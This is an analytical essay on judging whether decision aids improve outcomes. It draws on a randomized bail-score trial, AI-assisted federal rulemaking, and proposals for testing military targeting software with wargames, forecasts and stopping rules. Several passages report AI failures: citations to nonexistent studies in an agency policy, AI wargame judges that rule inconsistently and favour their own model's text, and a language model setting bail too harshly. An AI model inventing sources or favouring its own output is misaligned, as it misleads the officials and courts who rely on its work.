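At the first hearing after an arrest, the judge (officially a court commissioner) mostly chooses between a signature bond, which lets people go free if they sign a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which requires them to deposit money first. The judge has to consider whether the person will miss court or commit a new crime.

The Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender, to rate the risks of missing court and of new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A fixed formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation. The assessment is a weighted checklist, much closer to the older military aids than to Maven. But judges use it as officers use Maven's recommendations, and they may ignore it.

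*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them only for even-numbered cases. The trial therefore randomized cases, not judges. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job or family.

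The interim data cover 1,891 people. The judge gave signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without the score and in 705 of the 948 cases with it. The judge's choice matched the recommendation in 70 percent of cases without the score and 76 percent with it, so the score did influence some decisions. Some became harsher and others more lenient, and the changes roughly canceled out.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024) reported the final results. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, the share given signature bonds fell from 58 percent without the printout to 45 percent with it. Yet across the whole trial, 28 percent of people in the printout group committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent in the other group, a difference probably due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities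 didn't change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The score may have been poor at telling risky people from safe ones, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have done little to deter people. Griffin and colleagues estimate that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5 percent of arrested people.

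If that is right, even a much better score could have achieved little, because the decision it informed had little influence on the result. In the group with a score of 5, the printout moved about 13 people in 100 from signature bonds to cash bail. If 5 percent of those 13 responded to bail, the printout would have changed the behavior of about one person in 150. Similarly, a military staff might choose the best bridges to strike and still achieve little if the enemy army doesn't need supplies.

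The county planned to print the scores for all eligible defendants from January 3, 2020, four years before the final results, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). A measure of usage like the one in Hegseth's memorandum would have risen sharply that month.

### What a detained person would have done

Determining whether an aid improves individual decisions is harder than counting crimes. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody sees the mistake if the judge detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

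Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge decides 100 cases without a score and 100 similar cases with one.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 56 | 60 |
| Released, new crime | 14 | 15 |
| Detained, behavior if released unknown | 30 | 25 |

The share of released people who commit a crime is 20 percent in both columns, so by that measure the score made no difference.

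*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) offers a better method. Because the trial assigned cases at random, the two groups should contain about the same number of people, *N*, who would commit no crime if released. Without the score, the judge released 56 of them and needlessly detained *N* − 56. With the score, the judge released 60 and needlessly detained *N* − 60. *N* is unknown, but it cancels when the two figures are subtracted, leaving four fewer needless detentions with the score. The score also led to one more crime by a released person, so the judge made three fewer mistakes in total.

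Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. If a needless detention is a quarter as bad as a new crime, the four avoided detentions offset the extra crime. A government that thinks detention matters less than that should prefer the judge without the score. The trial can't determine how to weigh the two mistakes, which is a judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense.

The method also allows a comparison with using the score alone, although no group in the trial had its bail set that way. When the judge released someone, the researchers know what happened and can check whether the score would have been right. When the judge detained someone who would also have been detained under the score, both decisions were right or both were wrong, so the unknown outcome doesn't affect the comparison. It does matter for people the judge detained who would have been released under the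 score. With five such people, the score might have produced anywhere from five fewer mistakes than the judge to five more. The researchers can therefore give only a range, which is narrow when the judge and the score usually agree.

In the interim data from Dane County, where the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, the method found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy from seeing the recommendation. The score alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by imposing more needless cash bail, especially on non-white arrestees. Ben-Michael and colleagues also used Llama 3, an open language model, to decide the same cases, and it was too harsh as well. The comparison was uneven, because the judge had the police account and could hear from the lawyers, while Llama 3 had only the facts that go into the score. Much stronger models have since replaced Llama 3,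 so the result is little evidence of what a current model could do with the full file.

The method has a more basic limit, which its inventors acknowledge. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if bail would not have stopped them. If Griffin and colleagues are right about how few people bail deters, a judge could become much more accurate by this standard without preventing many crimes. Accuracy is a better measure than a count of recommendations, but it still doesn't measure the result the county wanted.

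### Writing and repealing federal rules

The Trump administration has used AI for decisions that affect many more people, with far less testing. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, let the public comment, and respond to significant comments in the final version, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). Repealing a rule generally requires the same steps.

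In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group associated with Elon Musk, built a tool to find rules to repeal. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which draws on a Washington Post report, says DOGE planned to analyze about 200,000 regulations and mark about 100,000 for deletion. The tool had already helped decide on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. In the slides describing the plan, DOGE also forecast trillions of dollars in saved compliance costs, according to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*. Savings are closer to a result than the number of deletions, but this figure was a forecast, and a full account would also include the harm the deleted rules had prevented.

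DOGE pitched a tool called SweetREX to the housing department that summer. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* reports that the software would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule, and that staff would make the final decision. But the instructions made elimination "the default case", and staff who disagreed had to note their reasons in a spreadsheet. Disagreeing therefore took more effort than agreeing, whereas Talbert wanted questioning a target to take no more effort than approving it.

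DOGE claimed the tool would cut the time for rulemaking by at least 90 percent. In one example, a review of more than 100,000 public comments would supposedly take 2.4 hours instead of 36. In 36 hours, one person would have about 1.3 seconds per comment, and a team of ten would have about 13 seconds. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that such reviews often took weeks, so DOGE seems to have compared its software with a manual review too fast to be careful.

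The Transportation Department has been just as open about wanting volume. In December 2025 a presenter told more than 100 employees that Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations, according to ProPublica. The demonstration produced a document that resembled a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the binding text that would enter the Code of Federal Regulations.

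The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff the following month that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule could be ready for White House review within 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, adding, "We're flooding the zone." Mike Horton, the department's former acting AI chief, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

The case for speed is reasonable. If a rail-safety rule would prevent 20 deaths a year, each year of delay means 20 more deaths. Public comments also give the agency a chance to fix a rough draft. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* makes a good case for using AI more narrowly, to search a huge body of rules for duplication and conflicts with the law. It also warns that courts could strike down a final rule full of errors.

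People still have to check a quick draft, and the Transportation Department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys. Agencies are also using AI to process comments on rules. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that judges whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule. That could save a lot of reading, but a comment from one engineer who has found a dangerous flaw matters more than a thousand comments that only express approval.

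### Five bad footnotes

Little is known about the results. FedScoop's source could not tell whether the housing department had written or repealed any rule because of SweetREX. The Transportation Department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished when ProPublica reported on it. No court seems to have ruled yet on a regulation that an agency admits drafting with AI.

In the closest case, from June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services required grant-funded programs for preventing teen pregnancy to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body functions. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the department cited seven studies to support this. A lawyer for the groups that sued checked them and found that two did not exist and three had not appeared in the journals named. The real articles that the department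 might have meant didn't support its claims.

Federal judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". That is an inference, since nobody has proved that the department used AI. His *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued on August 19, at least partly blocked the department from carrying out the policy until a final ruling.

Better software might not have saved the policy. Congress reserved three-quarters of the program's money for approaches that rigorous studies had proved effective, and the department acknowledged a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy. A tool that cited only real papers would probably have found no papers that met this requirement. The officials had chosen the policy without the evidence the law required, which fits the view that leaders' decisions matter more than their tools.

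The case also shows how quickly a civil government can learn that its reasons for a policy are bad. Opponents sued in July, and the judge blocked the policy 36 days later. But a court examines whether an agency acted lawfully and explained itself, not whether its policy works, so a rule with accurate citations could survive review and still have no effect on teen pregnancy.

### What carries over to war

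The most useful lesson from Dane County is that an aid can change decisions without changing results. Officers may follow Maven's recommendations more often each month, and the recommendations may become more accurate, without the war going any better. It is worth checking whether a decision can affect the result before trying to improve it.

The selective labels problem also exists in war, where it probably pushes commanders toward more strikes. Everyone sees the mistake if they spare a suspected launcher and it fires, but they may never learn that a building they bombed would not have mattered. Judges face a similar imbalance, because a crime by someone they released can make the news and a needless night in jail rarely does.

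The statistics apply less well to war. Dane County supplied 1,891 separate cases, and what one person did after release hardly affected the others. US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran, but the strikes were all part of one war with one political outcome. Randomly withholding an aid from some strikes could show whether the aid reduced civilian deaths per strike, but not whether it helped to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, because all the strikes contributed to that result together.

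Dane County also had clear goals: fewer crimes, fewer missed court dates and fewer days in jail. It could count all three for two years. Washington's aims in Iran were less fixed and harder to check.

Military aids are also harder to test because the enemy adapts. An army can learn to fool targeting software, so a careful trial from the spring may be out of date by the autumn. A score based on criminal records that works this year will probably work next year, because arrested people can't rewrite their records before a hearing. Rule-writing also has opponents, such as the lawyer who checked the footnotes, but that lawyer had every reason to expose the department's mistakes in public, whereas an enemy who finds a flaw in an attacker's software will keep quiet about it.

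## How to test a decision aid against the end state

A trial could settle much of the dispute by having similar staffs try to win the same war, some with a decision aid and some without, and recording which ones reach the end state. People who think speed wins wars should expect the staffs with the aid to succeed more often, while those who think policy decides the result should expect little difference when force can't achieve the aim.

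The critics expect harm mainly when superiors judge a staff by its output. To test that, the organizers would also have to judge half the staffs in each group by targets struck and the other half by the end state. If the aid hurt only the staffs judged by targets struck, that measure would be the cause. If it hurt both halves, the speed itself would probably be doing damage.

### Five rungs of measurement

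Published tests mostly measure something easier to measure than the end state. They can be ordered from the easiest measurement to the one that matters most.

| Rung | In the river example | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Speed and volume | The software lists 300 ways to drop a bridge in an hour | DASH-2, MASH, the Scarlet Dragon staffing figures |
| 2. Validity of the recommendation | The plan has enough fuel and the right bomb | DASH-3 |
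| 3. Whether it changed the decision | The commander picks a different bridge | The West Point, Israeli and Australian experiments |
| 4. Effect on the ground | Fewer trucks reach the front | The Somalia comparison, without a proper control group |
| 5. Movement toward the end state | The enemy withdraws and accepts terms | For a military aid, apparently none; for a civil one, the Dane County trial |

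An aid can do well on one measure and fail on the next. Suppose it changes 20 of a commander's 100 decisions, 12 for the better and 8 for the worse. The net gain is four good decisions, but counting how often the commander followed the software would make the gain look much bigger. An aid that never changes a decision can still save time and staff, but it can't improve the choice of targets.

Scale AI calls for comparative trials to find which tools improve planning speed, the quality of courses of action, the identification of risks and staff performance under pressure. These trials would mostly measure planning rather than progress toward the end state. Scale AI is right that there is "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and purchasing. But it also sells planning software, and in the same paper it asks for an "aggressive, force-wide surge" in experiments and for industry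 experts to help build the tests. A surge would be good for its business whatever the trials found. The Pentagon could reasonably accept the proposal but keep vendors out of choosing the scenarios, judges and measures.

### Official evaluations of Maven

Public reports by government auditors and testers contain very little about how well Maven works. Part of the difficulty is that the name covers two connected systems. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs software that picks out possible targets in images. The Maven Smart System draws on that software and many other data feeds, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

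The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the NGA's part of Maven as one of 13 AI purchases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). NGA officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. The officials later found they couldn't hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They are now adding metrics and performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

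That account usefully shows how haste affected the agency's purchase of Maven, but the auditors didn't test how well the software performed. The Department of War's inspector general has evaluated how the agency integrated Maven, but the report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, is classified. Its one recommendation is also classified and remains open.

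The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent authority on whether weapons work in realistic conditions, is the obvious office to test Maven. Maven seems to meet at least two of the office's criteria for oversight, which are high interest from Congress or the Pentagon and support for a critical warfighting mission. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has chapters on the F-35 fighter and on older command software, but none devoted to Maven. The report covers the year to September 2025, before the Iran war, so a later edition may differ.

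In the same year, the office completed two reports that Senate appropriators had requested on the Joint Fires Network, which shares targeting data between forces. Congress could request similar reports on Maven. They would probably assess only the effect on the ground, because the office judges whether a unit equipped with a system can carry out its mission and leaves the purpose of the mission to others.

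Independent tests are valuable partly because they often show that systems fall short. DOT&E was able to judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems that year and found only four fully effective, or 36 percent. Over the previous nine years, the share found fully effective was 53 percent.

The office has much less capacity than it did. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), its authorized civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, after Hegseth ordered cuts, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. In *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, Scanlon (2026) reports that in February the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly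 110 programs being fast-tracked to the field.

Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense authorization bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). POGO, a watchdog group, describes the bill as almost done. Even under such a provision, a staff could respect human authority in every strike and not know whether its software was helping.

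Other proposals come closer to testing. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee criticizes the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" to training and doctrine. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically, and the Pentagon agreed. GAO also issued a draft guide in September on testing commercial products before buying them, according to *GAO Releases Draft Guide on COTS Testing & Evaluation* (Jamison, 2026). The guide could be useful for Maven's successors, since the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted by Croxton, calls the department "a commercial-first organization".

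### Randomized wargames

Wargames are the most practical way to reach the top rung, because the same war can start again as often as the organizers like. A fair trial would go roughly like this:

1. The organizers write down the end state, including what would count as reaching it, before they recruit anyone.
2. They draw lots to decide which teams get the aid. Every team gets the same information and the same amount of training and playing time.
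3. Live opponents, free to respond as they like, play against each team without knowing whether it has the aid.
4. A clerk reduces each team's plans to plain orders, so that AI-written prose doesn't give the aid away.
5. Judges who don't know which teams had the aid decide whether each team reached the end state.

The judges need as much scrutiny as the players. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested AI judges on 378 scripted actions from nine games. For each action, a judge set a target number, and a 20-sided die roll against that number decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and had each judge rule again. Between 14 and 16 percent of outcomes changed when the judge chose the target freely, compared with 3 to 6 percent when it started from a rulebook figure that it could adjust.

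An overall success rate can hide this. A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the changes mostly canceled out, so the number of successes changed by only eight. Epstein measured the judges' consistency but not their accuracy, and a rulebook can also give consistent but wrong results. The judge also shouldn't run on the same model as the aid, because earlier research cited by Epstein found that AI judges tend to favor their own text.

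### Ninety-three games in each group

Suppose teams without the aid reach the end state in 50 percent of games, and the organizers want to be able to detect a rise to 70 percent. They accept a 5 percent chance of seeing an effect that isn't there, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting one that is. The usual formula for the number of games in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

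Here p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.7 and p̄ is their average, 0.6. The number 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The formula gives (1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.678)² ÷ 0.04, or about 93 games in each group and 186 in total.

| Success rate with the aid, against 50% without | Games in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% | 388 |
| 70% | 93 |
| 80% | 39 |

A war college that ran one game a week would need more than three and a half years to play 186 games, and by then the software would be out of date. Several colleges could share the work, or one college could run many short games at once. A trial with only 20 games in each group would detect the rise to 70 percent about one time in four, so failing to find a difference would be very weak evidence that there is none.

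Judging errors increase the number of games a trial needs. If judges randomly got 15 percent of the final results wrong, true success rates of 50 and 70 percent would appear as 50 and 64 percent, and the organizers would need 196 games in each group instead of 93. This is only an illustration, because Epstein's figures are for disagreement on single actions, but improving the judges could save many games.

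The critics' prediction is the hardest to test because the organizers must find out whether the aid's effect depends on how superiors judge the staff. They have to measure that effect separately under each of two ways of judging, using half of the games for each, and then compare the results. Detecting an effect of the same size then takes about four times as many games, or roughly 740.

The results of even a perfectly run trial would depend on how the game's organizers imagine the enemy. CSET, the Georgetown center that published *Beyond Targeting*, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which there are no accurate models. An aid that is good at finding bridges will win games if the organizers assume that the enemy army needs its supplies, but it may look useless if they assume that the army can live off the land. The organizers should therefore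 play several versions of the game with different assumptions about the enemy. An aid that helps in all of them is much more promising than one that helps only against the enemy its developers had in mind.

### Giving some headquarters the aid first

A staggered introduction would provide evidence from real operations. All the combatant commands already have Maven, so it is too late to withhold the system itself, but the Pentagon is still adding features such as supply-chain data and tools for modeling and simulation. The Pentagon could draw lots to decide which headquarters get a new feature now and which get it six months later, and compare the two groups in the meantime. Commanders might object to waiting, but software rarely reaches everyone on the same day, and a lottery is a fair way to choose who goes first.

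There are only about a dozen combatant commands, and few are fighting at any one time. Suppose four are, and two get the feature first. There are six ways to choose two commands out of four, so even if the feature were useless, the two commands with it would do better than the two without it one time in six. The commands also face different enemies with different aims, so their political results are very hard to compare.

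The design works better for smaller units and effects that show up sooner. A test across dozens of targeting cells could give a reasonable estimate of how often strikes hit empty buildings or harm civilians. A single headquarters could also switch a feature on and off in randomly chosen weeks, though one week's strikes would affect what the staff faced the next week. Officers who change jobs or share files would blur the comparison, usually making a real effect look smaller.

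### Replaying past campaigns

Analysts can also give an aid the information a staff had on each day of an old campaign and see what it recommends. They can repeat this test hundreds of times at little expense. For example, they could check whether the aid would have detected in 1999 that the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had moved, which the State Department already knew.

A language model's training data may include the disaster, though, so analysts could test the model on secret records, events from after its training, or files with the names and places changed. They should also include ordinary strikes that caused no trouble, to measure false alarms. An aid that raised 400 warnings to catch one embassy would score well on a test made up only of famous mistakes, but people would probably ignore its warnings in a real war.

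Replays are much weaker evidence about strategy. If an aid recommended putting ships near the Strait of Hormuz before the first strike on Iran, analysts could agree that the advice was sensible, but they couldn't know how Iran would have responded. This is the selective labels problem from bail decisions, except that the unobserved outcome is the course of a whole war.

### Forecasts that someone scores later

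In a real war, a military staff can write down what it expects a strike to achieve, with a probability and a date, and check the forecast when the date arrives. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

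Here is an invented set of forecasts from a staff that is about to bomb the third of four bridges.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge will be unusable for a week | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Truck traffic to the front will halve within 14 days | 0.8 | No | 0.64 |
| The enemy will bring in barges within 10 days | 0.3 | Yes | 0.49 |
| The enemy army will stop attacking within 30 days | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
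| The enemy government will agree to talks within 60 days | 0.4 | No | 0.16 |

The average is 0.332, which is worse than answering 50 percent every time. The staff predicted almost perfectly whether the bomb would work, but did badly at predicting what dropping the bridge would achieve. Five forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by. After about a hundred, a headquarters could see whether its forecasts were better than guesses, and whether officers with the aid forecast better than those without it.

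Officers who exaggerate can expect a worse (higher) score. If they believe an event has a 60 percent chance and write 60 percent, their expected score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If they write 90 percent to please a superior, it rises to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. They could still improve their average by choosing easy questions, so someone outside the staff should write the questions.

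An accurate forecast also doesn't prove that the strike caused the result. An enemy might agree to talks because of a blockade instead. The staff should therefore write down two probabilities, one for what will happen if it strikes and one for what will happen if it doesn't. If it puts the chance of talks at 40 percent with the strike and 38 percent without, it expects the strike to add only two points, and the commander might reasonably decide not to strike.

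The staff can normally score only one of the two forecasts, the one for striking or the one for not striking, because only one of those happens. But sometimes a commander has enough aircraft for only one of two targets that seem equally valuable. If a coin toss decided which to strike first, analysts could use many such pairs to score both kinds of forecast and estimate the strikes' local effects. They still couldn't isolate the strikes' effect on the end state, because both targets in each pair belong to the same war.

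### What to record during a war

Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor in November 2026 that a military that doesn't assess the effects of operations involving AI can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse. It also doesn't learn from its mistakes. On this view, a military would learn less from 13,000 strikes whose effects nobody examined than from a hundred that analysts followed up. This seems right for effects beyond immediate damage. A crew soon knows that a launcher has stopped firing, but someone has to look for evidence that the enemy has changed its plans.

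To connect those effects with the software, a headquarters would need to record more than the strikes it carried out:

- The recommendations that officers declined. Without these, nobody can tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.
- The reason for each refusal, in a sentence. If 30 officers reject targets because of old imagery, the developers know what to fix.
- The time an officer spent on the file, and which evidence the officer opened.
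- Options that the software didn't generate.

The first three would help answer The Washington Institute's question about whether analysts in the Iran war know when to doubt a machine's recommendation. They could also reveal tiredness. If officers reject 10 percent of recommendations in the first hour of a shift and 1 percent in the last, and the software assigns files at random, the recommendations probably haven't improved, and the officers may be tired.

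Options the software misses are harder to record, because its output doesn't show them. Officers could write down one or two of their own options before they open the software's list. Once a week, a separate team could work from the same intelligence without the aid. If the team often suggests waiting, negotiating or attacking a different part of the supply system, and the software never does, the headquarters has found a gap in the software's options.

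Writing reasons for 1,000 recommendations a day, at 30 seconds each, would take more than eight hours of staff time. To reduce this, software could record the times and prompt for a full explanation in only a random 5 percent of cases. Superiors would also have to avoid making the share of refusals a new target, or officers would start rejecting good recommendations to look careful.

CSET suggests putting one officer in each unit in charge of documenting the software's flaws and users' mistakes, much as the armed services already do for accidents. It also recommends sharing performance data with outside analysts and recertifying units regularly. GAO found that officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency kept no such record when they learned that an AI system for assessing storm damage struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, so colleagues using the same contract may not benefit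 from what they learned.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping rule is a commitment, made before the strikes begin, to halt or reconsider if a specified result hasn't appeared by a set date. For the river, the rule might be, "If truck traffic to the front hasn't fallen by a third by day 14, the theater commander will stop the attacks on bridges and review the objective." This rule specifies a measure, a threshold, a date and a person who has to act. Commanders should write it before the campaign starts because, once it is under way, they can nearly always find a reason to continue for another week.

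The date has to allow for slow effects and the way the targets depend on each other. In the river example, the staff would do better to set it a few days after the last bridge is expected to be down.

A headquarters needs a similar rule for the aid itself, such as going back to its older procedure if a monthly check finds that more than 5 percent of approved targets rested on outdated information. Civil agencies make such decisions. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in survey answers. It decided before full use that the tool didn't improve on existing methods enough to justify the extra cost.

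Checking the results repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. Suppose analysts compare cells with and without the aid at five evenly spaced points, and stop the first time the difference is significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the aid has no effect, they have about a 14 percent chance of concluding that it does. Requiring significance at about the 1.6 percent level at each check brings that chance back to 5 percent.

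An enemy that learned the rule could hold out until day 15 or hide its trucks from the sensors that count them, so the threshold has to stay secret during the war. An inspector general could keep a sealed copy so that nobody could quietly rewrite the rule after two weeks of bad results.

### Whether end states can be scored at all

Many officers would object that political results come too late and are too disputed to score an aid against. The Iran war seems to prove their point. Turse and Pakistan Today judged much the same facts differently because they disagreed about whether partial success counts.

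Writing the conditions down beforehand would remove much of that disagreement. In February 2026 the administration could have listed three conditions to be met within six months: inspectors had fully accounted for Iran's uranium, Iran had fewer than 500 ballistic missiles left, and at least as many ships were passing through the Strait of Hormuz as before the war. It could also have decided how much weight to give each condition and how to score partial success. People would still argue about whether these were the right aims and how many missiles Iran had, but they could no longer settle the argument by changing the aims afterward.

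Leaders have reasons to avoid writing down their war aims. Vague aims leave room for a deal and make it easier to declare victory. A sealed statement would preserve some of that room during the war. If a government won't write down its aims even in secret, nobody can show that a decision aid served them, and officials should be much more cautious about crediting the software with victory.

Some results also take years to appear. In the meantime, a staff can score early signs that usually came before a settlement in past wars. This is imperfect, but the alternative in practice is to score targets struck, which are usually less closely connected to the settlement.

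The objection is strongest when it comes to causes. Even if everyone agreed that the Iran war had failed, Arquilla would blame strategic air power, with or without AI, and one war can't show whether he is right. Comparing 93 wars fought with an aid to 93 fought without it is impossible, so the evidence has to come in pieces. Real operations can test whether the aid improves decisions and their immediate effects, and wargames and forecasts can test whether those effects lead toward the end state. An aid needs less testing if officers make the same choices with it as without it. Its owners can then judge it by the time it saves, without running 186 wargames.
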